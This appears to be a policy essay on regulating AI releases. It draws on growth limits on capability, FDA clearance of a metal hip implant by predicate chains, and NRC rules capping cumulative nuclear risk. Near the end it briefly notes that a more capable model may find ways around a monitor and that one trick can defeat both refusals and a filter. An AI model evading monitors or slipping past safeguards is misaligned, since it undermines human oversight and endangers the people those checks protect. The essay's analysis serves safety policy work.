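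Approving every release takes a lot of staff. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) made this point about OpenAI's proposal for compulsory federal testing before release. Under that plan the agency could not block a model, and a developer could go ahead if the agency missed its deadline, so testing would be truly compulsory only if the agency could keep up with every frontier release. Under the MONITOR Act a slow agency would presumably delay models instead, which would put it under pressure to approve small updates quickly. A developer that released more often would add to that pressure, even unintentionally.

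The agency, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is small. The June draft would have authorised $100 million a year for it, compared with its current $15 million, according to a question-and-answer document from Rep. Trahan's office.

Vague definitions can also take years to settle. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, the United States still has no settled definition of a "critical" cyber incident that companies must report, four years after Congress passed a law on reporting them. "Substantially modified" could take as long to define, and AI companies may release dozens of models in the meantime.

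### Why a limit on growth is harder to split

Representative Sara Jacobs's office outlined the SAFE AI Act in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), emphasising penalties, safety frameworks and an emergency power to stop dangerous models. Hashim and colleagues report that the later discussion draft would also let CAISI require companies to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or on the inputs they use to develop models.

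A developer can get round a limit on each release by splitting a large step into small ones, but a limit on growth takes away the benefit of doing so. Let C(t) be the capability of a developer's best model at time t, in years. The rule is

C(t) − C(t − 1) ≤ g,

where g is the most that capability may rise in a year. The number of releases does not appear in the formula. If g is 12 points, a company can use its allowance in one release or in twelve, but it ends the year in the same place.

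The rule has to apply to every twelve-month period, because with calendar years a company could gain 12 points on 31 December and another 12 the next day. It also has to cover all of a company's models together, or the company could get a new allowance by starting a new product line.

If every existing developer has the same limit, the industry's best score can't rise faster than g. Suppose g is 12 points a year and the two leading companies' best models score 100 and 95. A year later, their models can score at most 112 and 107, so the industry's best score has risen by at most 12 points. A new company with no earlier models would need a separate rule, for example that its first model may not score higher than the leader's models are allowed to.

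A rate limit still allows capability to rise indefinitely. It also doesn't measure risk directly, and total risk could grow without any increase in frontier capability if more companies reached the frontier or more people used the models. But a rate limit can space out new levels of capability so that defenders have time to prepare for each one. A ceiling on absolute risk would still be necessary for dangers that defenders can't prepare for, however slowly capability rises.

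*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing slightly differently, as controlling when companies in a country develop AI above a specified level of capability. For instance, a government could ban anyone from building a model that scores above 120 until 2028. Unlike a bare rate limit, this ties each level to a date, so somebody has to consider whether the level is safe before companies reach it.

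Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also wants the law to control the pace. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation built on five principles: risk assessment requirements, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI without people), and pacing the frontier. Amodei considers a complete stop neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, but he thinks developers now need to slow down enough to get through a dangerous period safely.

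The proposal fits Anthropic's argument that it dropped its own commitment to pause because of a collective-action problem, since a law that slowed every American developer would remove much of that problem. But Anthropic's lobbying has been less ambitious. In October, Politico published a draft bill the company had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might even make dangerous releases harder to prevent. Amodei's essay came out the following month and describes voluntary steps Anthropic has taken towards the five principles.

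### Objections to a limit on growth

There is no agreed unit of capability. Tests become too easy, companies may not get the best performance out of their models, and a gain of 12 points could matter much more at one end of a scale than at the other. A regulator would have to choose a set of tests and keep old and new versions comparable, which OpenAI and Anthropic have found difficult even for their own models. A bill described by the Office of Rep. Whitesides would direct CAISI to monitor how well AI systems do AI research, which would provide some of the data a regulator would need.

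Limits on inputs, such as computing power, are easier to check but less closely related to danger. Suppose the law lets a company double its training compute each year, and better algorithms make the same compute three times as effective over that year. Effective compute then grows 6-fold. If AI systems speed up the research so that algorithms improve 6-fold instead, effective compute grows 12-fold without the company breaking the law. A regulator would have to keep tightening the input limit to hold progress steady. Input limits are therefore weakest against automated research, one of the main things supporters of pacing want to control.

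A limit on general capability would also slow medical research and the development of tools that defenders use. Regulators could limit only dangerous abilities, but a model that gets better at finding flaws in its own code usually gets better at finding them in other people's.

Another objection is that China would overtake the United States. Lifland and colleagues answer that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because they would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal. This is a fair point, but it doesn't account for progress that Chinese companies make on their own, which would matter more the longer the limit lasted. A strict limit would therefore probably need an international agreement eventually. Lifland and colleagues call their proposals tentative and see domestic rules as a possible first step towards such an agreement.

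A uniform limit could also protect the leading company. In the example with scores of 100 and 95, the second company can't catch up as long as the leader uses its full allowance. Letting companies that are behind improve their models faster until they reach the frontier would be fairer, but it would put more companies at the frontier and could raise the total risk.

The SAFE AI Act would allow CAISI to set a limit but not require it to. Most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem. The emergency power to halt a model would be available almost immediately. The frontier has recently risen by 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and at that pace it would rise by 21 points before a growth limit could begin. If the regulator then measured growth from the models available when the limit began, the baseline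 would include those 21 points.

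## Hip implants approved by comparison with earlier implants

Medical devices offer better evidence than AI about what happens after products are approved by comparison with earlier ones, because hospitals record how patients fare. Since 1976, makers have been able to sell most kinds of device in the United States after showing that a new device resembles one already on the market. DePuy, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, sold a metal hip implant in the United States this way. The implant failed so often that the company recalled it worldwide in 2010.

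### The 510(k) route

The Medical Device Amendments of 1976 created three classes of device. Class I covers low-risk products such as toothbrushes, class II covers moderate-risk ones such as infusion pumps, and class III covers high-risk ones, including many implants. Congress meant class III devices to go through premarket approval, in which the maker has to run a clinical trial and give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective.

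For most other devices, the maker uses a shorter route called 510(k), after a section of the law. The maker notifies the FDA at least 90 days before sales begin and shows that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one legally on the market, called the predicate. Laboratory tests and a description of the design are often enough. The predicate may have reached the market by the same route, and so may its own predicate, in a chain going back to devices sold before 1976 that the FDA had never assessed.

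*The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) points out that a finding of equivalence means only that the FDA considers a device no less safe and effective than its predicate. A device that its maker had recalled could still serve as a predicate, unless the FDA had formally removed it from the market or a court had ruled against it.

Some high-risk (class III) devices also used the shorter 510(k) route. Congress allowed this temporarily, until the FDA either moved a device to a lower class or required full approval for it. In 1990 Congress told the agency to set a schedule for these decisions. At the end of 2012, 19 types of class III device, including metal-on-metal hips, could still reach patients through 510(k).

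### The ancestors of the ASR

A conventional artificial hip has a metal head that turns in a plastic cup, and the plastic slowly wears away. The head and cup of DePuy's ASR were both cobalt-chrome metal, which was supposed to last longer in young and active patients. The resurfacing version capped the top of the thigh bone, and the ASR XL version replaced the whole joint.

The FDA cleared the ASR XL in July 2008 without a clinical study. Ardaugh and colleagues traced the device's ancestry using the agency's database and documents from its freedom of information office. They found 95 devices going back more than five decades, including 52 different cup components and 15 heads and sleeves.

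RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, summarized the study in *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers* (2013), which explains how DePuy established equivalence. DePuy relied on three features: the implant's surface, its metal-on-metal joint, and the size of its head, which was similar to earlier heads but larger. Each feature had a precedent, but no earlier device had combined all three. Ardaugh and colleagues call this a "split predicate". It is weak evidence of safety because each feature's safety record comes from devices without the other two, and the features can affect one another. For example, larger heads dislocate less easily, but surgeons later found corrosion where some large metal heads joined the stem.

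The chain of comparisons went back to three metal-on-metal hips from before 1976: the McKee-Farrar, the Ring and the Sivash. All three had gone out of use long before 2008 because patients who received them were much more likely to need revision, a further operation to repair or replace the implant.

DePuy's claim of equivalence may therefore have been true. A hip can be no worse than three earlier hips that surgeons had abandoned and still be much worse than the plastic-lined hip a patient would otherwise get. The problem is the choice of baseline, so keeping the same baseline for every comparison would not solve it. If regulators had compared every metal hip directly with the McKee-Farrar, the standard would have been stable but too low.

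The chain also allowed designs to drift. In principle, 510(k), like the European GAMAB rule, allows no increase in risk from a predicate to the new device. But reviewers mostly compare designs, and they cannot see how a small design change will affect patients. Suppose a head may be 5% wider than its predicate's and still count as similar. After ten such steps, the head is 63% wider than the first, and nobody has had to compare the two. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*, a case study of a surgical robot, attributes part of the drift to vague terms such as "intended use", which the FDA has let applicants interpret generously. Over time, the agency has cleared heavily altered and even novel devices as equivalent to established ones.

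### What the joint registries recorded

Several countries keep registries of joint replacements that record which implants need revision and when. Surgeons expect about 1% of hip implants to fail each year. The ASR failed at much higher rates, according to Cohen (2011) in *Out of joint*, an investigation for the medical journal *BMJ*, and Wienroth, McCormack and Joyce (2014) in *Precaution, governance and the failure of medical implants*.

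| Origin of the figure | Version | Years after surgery | Patients needing revision | Expected at 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian registry, 2007 | ASR | 2 | 5.2% | 2% |
| Registry for England and Wales, 2009 | resurfacing | 3 | 7.5% | 3% |
| Registry for England and Wales, 2010 | resurfacing | 5 | 12% | 5% |
| Registry for England and Wales, 2010 | XL | 5 | 13% | 5% |
| British Orthopaedic Association, 2011 | XL | 6 | up to 49% | 6% |

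The association gave its members 49% as the top of a range, so the registry's 13% is a more reliable estimate for the average patient. Even that was more than four times the registry's five-year rate for all hip replacements.

DePuy sold more than 93,000 ASR implants. If the English and Welsh rates held everywhere, between 11,000 and 12,000 of them would have needed revision within five years, compared with about 3,000 if they had performed like the average hip implant. Metal debris from the joint destroyed muscle and other soft tissue around it, and some patients had cobalt and chromium in their blood. A second operation is more likely to fail than the first. *Delays and Difficulties in Assessing Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants* (Rising, Reynolds and Sedrakyan, 2012) reports that more than 500,000 Americans received metal-on-metal hips from all makers, most of them between 2003 and 2010.

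The registries detected the failure, but the response was slow. Cohen reports that Stephen Graves, who directed the Australian registry and later helped trace the implant's ancestry, said the registry had warned DePuy and the Australian regulators 17 times between 2007 and 2009. DePuy blamed the way surgeons positioned the implant. It withdrew the ASR in Australia at the end of 2009, citing declining demand, and everywhere else in August 2010. In 2013 Johnson & Johnson offered about $2.47 billion to settle some 8,000 American claims, according to Wienroth and colleagues, though DePuy has never accepted that the hip was defective.

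### Whether a trial would have caught it

The resurfacing version provides a partial test. The FDA treated resurfacing as a new technique and required full approval, so DePuy had to run a clinical study. Two years after surgery, 4.9% of ASR patients had a fracture at the neck of the thigh bone. The FDA asked why an experienced surgeon was getting such results, and DePuy eventually withdrew its application. The FDA never approved the resurfacing version, while the XL went on sale through 510(k).

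The same study might not have stopped the XL, because surgeons remove the neck of the thigh bone in a total hip replacement, so those fractures could not have occurred. Ardaugh and colleagues give a better reason to think a trial would have stopped it, which is that the Australian registry showed a higher revision rate than for conventional hips after only nine months. But a registry has far more patients than a trial. In a trial with 200 patients in each group, the early Australian rate would mean about ten revisions after two years, compared with four at the expected rate. Chance alone could produce that difference, and the British regulator has objected that trials before approval may be too small and short to detect such problems.

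A trial could have looked for signs of trouble that appear before revision surgery. In 2007 a DePuy engineer presented two-year data in which 30% of women and 7.5% of men had markedly raised levels of metal in their blood. A study with a hundred women would almost certainly have detected this. The FDA might still have cleared the hip, but it would have had to decide how the metal affected patients, a question that the comparison with earlier hips let everyone avoid.

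### Whether weaker predicates mean more recalls

Judging the whole system takes data on many devices. *Association between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices* (Everhart et al., 2023) used an algorithm to extract the predicates (the earlier devices used for comparison) of 35,176 devices that the FDA cleared through 510(k) between 2003 and 2018. By the end of 2020, makers had recalled 11.4% of the devices for serious or moderate risks. Fewer than 1% of devices had predicates with three or more ongoing recalls, but their recall rate was 9.3 percentage points higher than that of devices whose predicates had none.

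Devices that cited more predicates had modestly more recalls (1.25 points for each standard deviation in the number cited), which fits the concern about split predicates. Devices whose newest predicate was older had slightly fewer recalls. An older predicate's faults have had longer to appear, and its age may also indicate slow-changing technology. Either way, the finding is a reason to prefer a predicate with a track record to the latest model.

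*Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023) examined 156 devices that had a class I recall, the most serious kind, between 2017 and 2021. Of the 127 whose predicates the researchers could identify, 44% had relied on a predicate that also had a class I recall. Later devices that the FDA authorised on the basis of predicates with a class I recall were 6.4 times as likely to have one themselves as matched controls (95% confidence interval 3.6 to 11.4).

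These results suggest, but do not prove, that devices inherit faults. Some types of device are harder to make safe than others, and matching may not remove that difference. Neither study measured the length of the whole chain, so neither shows that a device with 95 ancestors is more dangerous than one with five.

There is also weak evidence against the idea that long chains always make products worse. If each generation of devices were less safe than the last, the recall rate should rise. *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices* reports that about 11% of all 48,376 devices cleared between 2008 and 2023 had a recall, almost the same as in the earlier period. The evidence is weak because the two periods overlap and the newest devices have had little time to fail.

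Often nobody can check what a chain is based on. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* examined 11 meshes that each had more than 100 descendants. Two dated from before 1976, and six lacked the public summary that the law requires. The summaries for the other three mentioned laboratory tests but included neither the results nor any clinical data.

### The case for the shorter route

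According to *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021), the FDA cleared an average of 2,825 devices a year through 510(k) between 2008 and 2017, and gave full approval to 31. Full approval takes longer and costs more. Requiring a trial for every new version of a wheelchair or thermometer would delay useful products and drive out small companies, for little gain in safety. Pinar Karaca-Mandic, who worked on the study with Everhart, said the route "energizes innovation and competition", though she also wanted more guidance for devices with risky characteristics (*Certain 510(k) medical device characteristics are associated with recalls*, Medical Xpress, 2023, republished from a University of Minnesota release).

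Most devices cause no serious trouble. Dubin and colleagues found that only 0.8% of those cleared through 510(k) had a class I recall. The National Center for Health Research's *An FDA pathway to clear medical devices puts patients at risk* reports that the FDA has defended the route similarly, by comparing fewer than 150 recalls in five years with the more than 120,000 devices that have used it. That comparison understates the risk of recall, since it counts five years of recalls but a much longer period of clearances. Dubin and colleagues followed each device over time and estimated a 0.9% chance of a class I recall within nine years.

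In the same data, makers recalled 27% of fully approved devices and 11% of those cleared by comparison, and the risk of a class I recall was about seven times as high for fully approved devices. The FDA reserves full approval for the most dangerous devices and monitors them more closely, so these figures don't show that comparison is safer than a trial. But they do show that a trial doesn't guarantee a device is safe. RAPS's *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* describes later research on high-risk devices, more than a third of which had serious recalls. The researchers found no consistent link between those recalls and the evidence the makers had submitted before approval.

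Small changes also build up in devices that received full approval. A maker can modify an approved device by filing a supplement, often with little or no clinical data. Dubin and colleagues cite studies in which the median device had between 6.5 and 50 supplements, enough to make it quite different from the one in the original trial. Schmitt (2023) reports in *Higher recall risk for PMA-approved devices with supplements, study suggests* that supplements are associated with a roughly 30% higher risk of recall. An initial full assessment therefore protects patients only while the device still resembles the one in the trial.

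### What the FDA has changed

In 2011 the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government on health, recommended phasing out 510(k). The FDA kept it but narrowed its use. A 2012 law made it easier to move high-risk devices to full approval, and in 2016 the agency began requiring full approval for metal-on-metal total hips.

In September 2023 the FDA published a draft of *Best Practices for Selecting a Predicate Device*. Lockwood's *FDA new guidance for predicate devices* lists the draft's four recommendations. Makers should choose predicates that the FDA cleared using well-established methods, that perform at least as safely and as well as expected, that have no unresolved safety problems of certain kinds, and that have not been recalled because of their design. The second recommendation would have counted against the McKee-Farrar, the Ring and the Sivash, even though the FDA had never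 ordered them off the market. But the draft is not binding, and in early 2026 the FDA's guidance agenda still listed it as under construction.

### How far the case applies to AI

Approving AI models because they resemble earlier ones carries the same danger as approving hip implants that way. For example, any mistake in Anthropic's rating of Fable 5 would have carried over to Opus 5. The EU's shortcut for similarly safe models would have the same weakness if companies could chain comparisons. AI models could also be approved using the equivalent of split predicates. A new model might answer biology questions no better than one earlier model, use laboratory software no better than a second, and work unsupervised for no longer than a third. Each ability would have a precedent, but a model that combined them could help an attacker in ways that none of the three earlier models could.

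Researchers would find it much harder to trace the chain of comparisons behind an AI approval. US law requires a device maker to name its predicates, so Ardaugh and colleagues could reconstruct a chain of 95 devices. AI developers often do not say which models they compared theirs with, and even for gpt-oss the public record supports only one link. AI also has no equivalent of a joint registry, which counts both implants and failures. Registry data reveal within a few years that a hip implant fails in 13% of patients, but if a model added a tenth of a percentage point to the yearly chance of a catastrophe, there would probably be no sign of it until the catastrophe happened.

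Hip implants differ from AI models most in who bears the risk. A faulty hip harms the patient who has it. If a second company sells an equally bad one, more patients are hurt, but the first company's patients are in no more danger. A new hip is also used in place of another the surgeon could have chosen, whereas AI models accumulate, and each can add to a danger that everyone shares, including people who never use AI. The ASR case therefore shows how a safety standard can gradually lose its basis in evidence, but not how separate risks add up. Nuclear power is closer to AI in that respect, because successive changes to a plant can all add to the risk from the same reactor.

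## Nuclear plants that must count their earlier risk increases

Nuclear plant owners often want to change how their plants run, for example by testing a backup pump every six months instead of every three. Many of these changes make an accident slightly more likely. US regulators allow small increases in risk, but they also track each plant's total risk.

In Regulatory Guide 1.174, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) explains its approach to plant changes that need its approval. The current version is *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018). The guide is guidance, so a plant's owner may justify a change in another way.

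### How a plant estimates its risk

The main measure is core damage frequency, the expected number of accidents per reactor-year that damage the reactor's core. The NRC's most important limit is 10⁻⁴, or one such accident in 10,000 reactor-years. The figures below are per million reactor-years, so that limit becomes 100.

No plant runs long enough for engineers to measure this frequency directly, so they calculate it with a probabilistic risk assessment. They list the events that could start an accident, such as a broken pipe, a fire, an earthquake or a loss of power from the grid. For each event, they work out which combinations of further failures would damage the core and how likely each failure is. They then add up the frequencies of all these sequences to get the core damage frequency.

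Suppose a plant loses grid power once every 50 years, its emergency generators all fail in one of every 1,000 such cases, and staff then fail to restore power in time in one in ten of those cases. This sequence has a frequency of 0.02 × 0.001 × 0.1, or 2 per million reactor-years. Core damage almost never happens, but staff test the generators regularly, so engineers have data on how often the generators fail.

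Analysts estimating a nuclear plant's risk can't simply multiply the failure rates of machines that might fail for the same reason. If two generators each fail one time in 50 for unrelated reasons, both fail one time in 2,500. But if contaminated fuel also stops both one time in 1,000, the chance of losing both is more than three times as high.

The calculation omits some causes of accidents. The NRC accepts, for instance, that nobody can yet explicitly calculate how a company's management affects a plant's risk. In an older critique, the Union of Concerned Scientists argued that the calculations also relied on assumptions that contradicted experience. One was that plants always met safety requirements, although plants reported more than a thousand violations a year. Another was that reactor pressure vessels could not fail, although brittle metal had forced the Yankee Rowe plant to shut down.

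Under the current guide, the assessment should reflect the plant as built and its actual operating record, which addresses part of this criticism. The total risk is still much less certain than a single figure makes it look. A change in risk is easier to estimate because it usually depends on only part of the calculation. AI developers prefer marginal risk for a similar reason.

### Small increases under a fixed ceiling

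The NRC also limits the frequency of large early releases, which are accidents where radioactive material escapes before evacuation or other measures can protect people nearby. A change has to meet both sets of limits.

| Increase in core damage frequency | Increase in large early releases | How the NRC treats the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| below 1 | below 0.1 | considers it without requiring a calculation of the total |
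| 1 to 10 | 0.1 to 1 | considers it only if the totals are below 100 and 10 |
| above 10 | above 1 | does not normally consider it |

The totals come from safety goals the agency adopted in 1986. Under those goals, the risk from nuclear plants should be at most 0.1% of the other risks the public faces. The agency uses core damage frequency as a proxy for the risk of dying later from cancer, and the frequency of large early releases as a proxy for the risk of dying soon after an accident.

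The NRC allows only small increases in risk, although it could have let owners drop every precaution that was not strictly necessary for adequate protection. It chose the stricter policy because risk estimates are uncertain and new safety problems keep emerging, even in a mature industry. Besides meeting the numerical limits, the plant must keep several layers of protection in case one fails, maintain its safety margins and monitor the effects of the change. The limits are approximate, and the closer a proposal comes to one, the more carefully the agency examines it.

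The owner compares each proposed change with the plant as it is now, including all earlier changes, so the baseline moves. But for any increase above 1, the agency also compares the plant's total risk of core damage with 100, and that ceiling doesn't rise when the plant becomes riskier. It works like the fixed allowance in the twelve-release example, except that it limits the total risk, not just the part added since a certain date.

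The guide is more lenient about very small increases. It does not rule them out even if there are signs that a plant's total is considerably higher than 100, though the NRC then wants the owner to focus on lowering that total. The NRC (1997) described a stricter earlier draft, under which a plant already above the ceiling could have proposed only changes that did not raise its risk.

### What the owner must report about earlier changes

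Ideally, the plant's risk assessment already includes the effects of earlier changes. If the owner has submitted some changes for approval but not yet added them to the assessment, it should report the following with its new proposal:

- the calculated effect of each change on both measures, and the equipment or procedures involved
- any arguments it made without numbers
- any measures it promised in compensation
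- the results of monitoring since then

The owner can also list past changes that made the plant safer. If the plant's figures approach a limit, the NRC asks for the trend in total risk and the combined effect of earlier changes. It also asks whether the owner could make the new change with a smaller increase in risk.

Adding up the separate increases can give the wrong total because changes may interact. Suppose two backup systems each fail 1 time in 100, independently, so both fail together 1 time in 10,000. Doubling the failure rate of either one raises this to 2 in 10,000. Adding the two increases would give 3 in 10,000, but the true figure after both changes is 4 in 10,000. A risk assessment that is kept up to date with earlier changes avoids this error.

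### Several changes in a row

In a hypothetical example, a plant starts with a core damage frequency of 80 per million reactor-years, and its owner proposes seven changes. "Passes" means only that a change meets the numerical limit.

| Step | Proposal | Change | Total if it goes ahead | Judged by size alone | Judged with the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | test backup pumps less often | +6 | 86 | passes | passes |
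| 2 | allow longer generator repairs | +7 | 93 | passes | passes |
| 3 | inspect valves less often | +5 | 98 | passes | passes |
| 4 | allow longer repairs to a cooling system | +6 | 104 | passes | fails |
| 5 | add a backup power supply | −20 | 78 | passes | passes |
| 6 | propose step 4 again | +6 | 84 | passes | passes |
| 7 | remove a cooling pump | +12 | 96 | fails | fails |

(The guide refers to the plant's risk both as its "base" and as its "total". The table uses the stricter reading, which includes the proposed change.)

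The fourth change adds no more risk than the first, but it fails because the owner's earlier changes have already increased the risk. The owner can get it approved by reducing risk elsewhere. Under a rule based only on the size of each increase, the fourth change would have been approved immediately, and the owner would have had less reason to install the backup power supply.

The guide doesn't completely prevent an owner from splitting a large risk increase into smaller requests. The first three changes add 18 in total. The NRC would not normally have considered a single request for that much, but each change fits within the limits when submitted separately. The record of earlier changes lets the agency notice the splitting and object, and the ceiling limits how much risk the owner can add this way.

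An owner can also combine risk increases and reductions in one request, but the agency restricts such trades. For example, it does not want an owner to offset a higher risk from relatively common events, such as a broken steam-generator tube, by reducing the risk from rare earthquakes, because estimates for rare events are often less reliable, even though the calculated total might be the same.

The ceiling is weakest against very small increases. If the plant is at 98 and each new change adds 0.9, the third takes it past 100. The guide would not automatically stop the series there, because it doesn't require anyone to calculate the total for such small increases. The NRC would have to notice that the risk had become "considerably" higher than 100, and the NRC doesn't specify how much higher that is.

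### Changes that owners approve themselves

Plant owners can already make some changes without asking the NRC, as long as the changes do not increase the chance of an accident more than minimally. In July 2026, the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* proposed letting owners use calculated risk to show this. According to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), each change would have to add less than 0.5 to the core damage frequency, and the total would have to stay below 100.

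In one way this is stricter than the current guide, because even the smallest increases would count towards a ceiling. A plant that started at 80 could make about 40 changes of just under 0.5 before reaching the ceiling. But the agency would not review each change beforehand, and the owner would be responsible for calculating the total.

The committee, which advises the NRC, generally supported the proposal but warned that the draft offered little guidance on how to judge whether a change preserved enough safety margin and layers of protection. NRC staff currently check those judgements when they review similar requests. The committee recommended that early audits or inspections focus on these judgements.

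The proposal was not yet final in late October, when *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* (gHale, 2026) reported that a different rule was the first major change to reactor regulations completed under the same presidential order.

### Reactors that share a site

The NRC's limits apply to each reactor separately, so a site with six reactors has six allowances. If each reactor has a core damage frequency of 90 per million years, all six are below the ceiling, but the expected number of damaged cores at the site is 540 per million years. People who live nearby are exposed to the risk from all six.

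The disaster at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan showed that reactors on one site can also endanger one another. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off most of the site's power, and three of its six reactors melted down. An explosion at reactor 1 damaged equipment that workers were preparing to use at other reactors. Hydrogen from reactor 3 flowed through shared pipes into reactor 4's building, which exploded even though that reactor had no fuel in its core. Sharing equipment helped in one case, when a surviving generator at reactor 6 also supplied power to reactor 5.

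A separate core damage frequency for each reactor cannot show how often both will be damaged together. Suppose two reactors each have a core damage frequency of 50 per million years. If their accidents have unrelated causes, both cores are damaged in the same year only 0.0025 times per million years. Now suppose that 10 of each reactor's 50 come from floods that damage both cores. Both are then damaged in the same year at least 10 times per million years, about 4,000 times as often, although each reactor's frequency is still 50.

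Regulators responded to Fukushima mainly by improving emergency preparations. In 2012 the NRC ordered US plants to prepare equipment and plans for protecting all the reactors on a site at once. Canada's regulator went further in measuring risk and asked Ontario Power Generation to assess its whole Pickering site. In 2019 the International Atomic Energy Agency published a method for assessing several reactors together. But the 2018 revision of Regulatory Guide 1.174 still gives its limits per reactor-year, and so does the July 2026 proposal. A ceiling for each AI model would similarly fail to limit the combined risk of several models.

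### The stricter European rule

GAMAB, a European transport rule, allows no increase in risk. If nuclear regulators applied it to the plant in the example, they would reject the first change, even though it would only have raised the total to 86.

GAMAB is simpler than the NRC's approach because nobody has to estimate the total risk or choose a ceiling. It also leaves designers some freedom, since the comparison covers the whole system. A train that takes slightly longer to stop could qualify if better signalling prevented enough collisions to compensate.

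However, under GAMAB a new system only has to match the existing level of safety, even if that level is poor, and there is no clear standard for a system with no predecessor. GAMAB also doesn't limit total harm if use grows. Suppose an old railway carries one billion passenger-kilometres a year and causes an average of two deaths a year. A replacement that is equally safe per passenger-kilometre but carries three billion would be expected to cause six deaths a year.

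Applied to AI, GAMAB would require a more capable model to have enough extra safeguards to cancel its added danger, and would require the developer to withdraw the old model. Comparing the two models would still be as difficult as comparing GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor.

Neither approach allows an operator more risk when a competitor is careless. Williams and colleagues note that nuclear power and transport both use marginal risk, but that measuring it against competitors is unusual.

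### What AI developers would need

To use a scheme like the NRC's, AI developers would need a risk model that connects a change in an AI system to the chance of harm. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) divides this work into describing each step from a source of danger to the harm, and then estimating how likely and severe the harm would be.

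They found that most public attempts had done only some of this. Companies mainly measured what their models could do, which is only one input to a risk estimate. The more detailed scenarios usually covered one area, such as cyberattacks or biological threats, and rarely included every step from the model to the harm. Published estimates also tended to leave out how one event changes the probability of another, which is the problem nuclear engineers face when generators share contaminated fuel.

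Researchers can fill some of the gaps. Where records of past attacks are missing, they can ask experts for probabilities in a structured way and check how accurate each expert's past estimates have been. They can then run the calculation thousands of times with different plausible values to get a range instead of a single figure.

The range can be very wide. Suppose an estimate multiplies the number of capable attackers, the share who try, the chance that a model gives them essential help and the chance that the attack then succeeds. If all four were off by a factor of three in the same direction, the result would be off by a factor of 81. If the errors were independent, the result would still typically be off by a factor of about nine. The NRC's bands are a factor of ten apart, so an error of that size could put a proposal in the wrong band.

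Nuclear engineers know how a plant's parts fit together because people designed them, and they can observe how often those parts fail. By contrast, Touzet and colleagues point out that AI developers have no complete blueprint of how a model works, because training produces its internal structure. Developers also have little historical data, and a model's behaviour in a laboratory may not predict what it does elsewhere.

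Developers could still collect data on safeguard failures, even though catastrophes are too rare to count. They could record how often filters miss dangerous requests, how long monitors take to raise an alarm and how often an automatic shutdown fails, as OpenAI's did in September 2026. They would count the eleven months in which Anthropic's biological weapons filters were off on some platforms as time out of service, just as a nuclear plant counts the time a generator is under repair.

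Such records would go out of date faster than those for pumps, because attackers look for weaknesses in safeguards and a more capable model may find ways around a monitor that worked on the previous one. Safeguards can also fail together. One trick could get a request past both a model's own refusals and a separate filter, so multiplying their failure rates would underestimate the chance that both fail.

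Developers who write safety cases would still need to do this work. Touzet and colleagues argue that a safety case does not aim to estimate the likelihood and severity of harm, and that a risk model should supply evidence for the safety case. They outline a system in which developers model the risks, independent experts audit the results, and regulators compare the results with limits they set in advance. Touzet and colleagues leave the choice of those limits to policymakers.

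Finally, an authority would have to know about every change that matters. The NRC receives requests from all US plants and keeps its own risk models of the operating ones, so it can check an owner's calculations. No AI regulator yet has comparable oversight, which would need to cover new tools, further training and weaker safeguards as well as new models. Developers' risk estimates would also have to be comparable before anyone could add them up, let alone divide a risk allowance among developers.

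AI developers could adopt one part of the nuclear system even without a reliable risk model. With each release, they could list every change since the last full assessment, along with its estimated effect, their arguments for it, the safeguards they promised and how those safeguards had performed. A reviewer could then see when a series of small changes had added up to a large one, although the list would not give the total increase in yearly risk.

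## What a release decision should assess

The scope of a release decision determines which increases in risk anyone can notice. A decision could cover one model, a chain of related models, all of one developer's models over a period, or all developers' models together. A list of every change since the last full assessment, for example, would describe only one model, so a developer with five models would need five lists, and none would include its rivals' releases.

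### Four units of assessment

Most release decisions cover one model. The developer tests the model and its safeguards, then compares the results with a baseline or a capability threshold. The developer already has most of the information it needs, and can respond by delaying the release, adding safeguards or limiting access. This kind of assessment catches a single large increase in risk. With a fixed threshold, it can also catch gradual progress once, when a model reaches the threshold, but it does not account for how many such models are in use.

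A developer can instead compare each model in a related series with a fixed anchor, such as the last fully assessed model, so that ten small upgrades count as one large one. US nuclear regulators do something similar when they ask a plant's owner about earlier changes. The developer needs the anchor's test results, tests that haven't become too easy, and preferably a working copy of the anchor. An outside evaluator or an agency such as the EU's AI Office could then demand a full assessment once a model differed too much from the anchor. The anchor's own risk must be acceptable, or the developer will repeat the mistake made with the hip implants.

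An assessment of all of a developer's models over a period also covers risk from separate product lines, cheap versions and systems that only staff use. Anthropic's Risk Reports are the closest example, though they set no limit. The developer needs to know how many people use each model, how often the safeguards fail and what an attacker could do with several models at once. Its senior management has to act on the result, because the remedy may be to withdraw an older model instead of delaying the new one.

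Adding up risks is difficult even inside one company. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, developers' policies mostly accept or reject each kind of danger separately and do not state an overall judgement. Nuclear regulators let some risks be traded off against others, but it is unclear whether an AI developer should be allowed to offset a greater danger from cyberattacks by reducing the danger from biological weapons, or whether one unacceptable danger should rule out the model.

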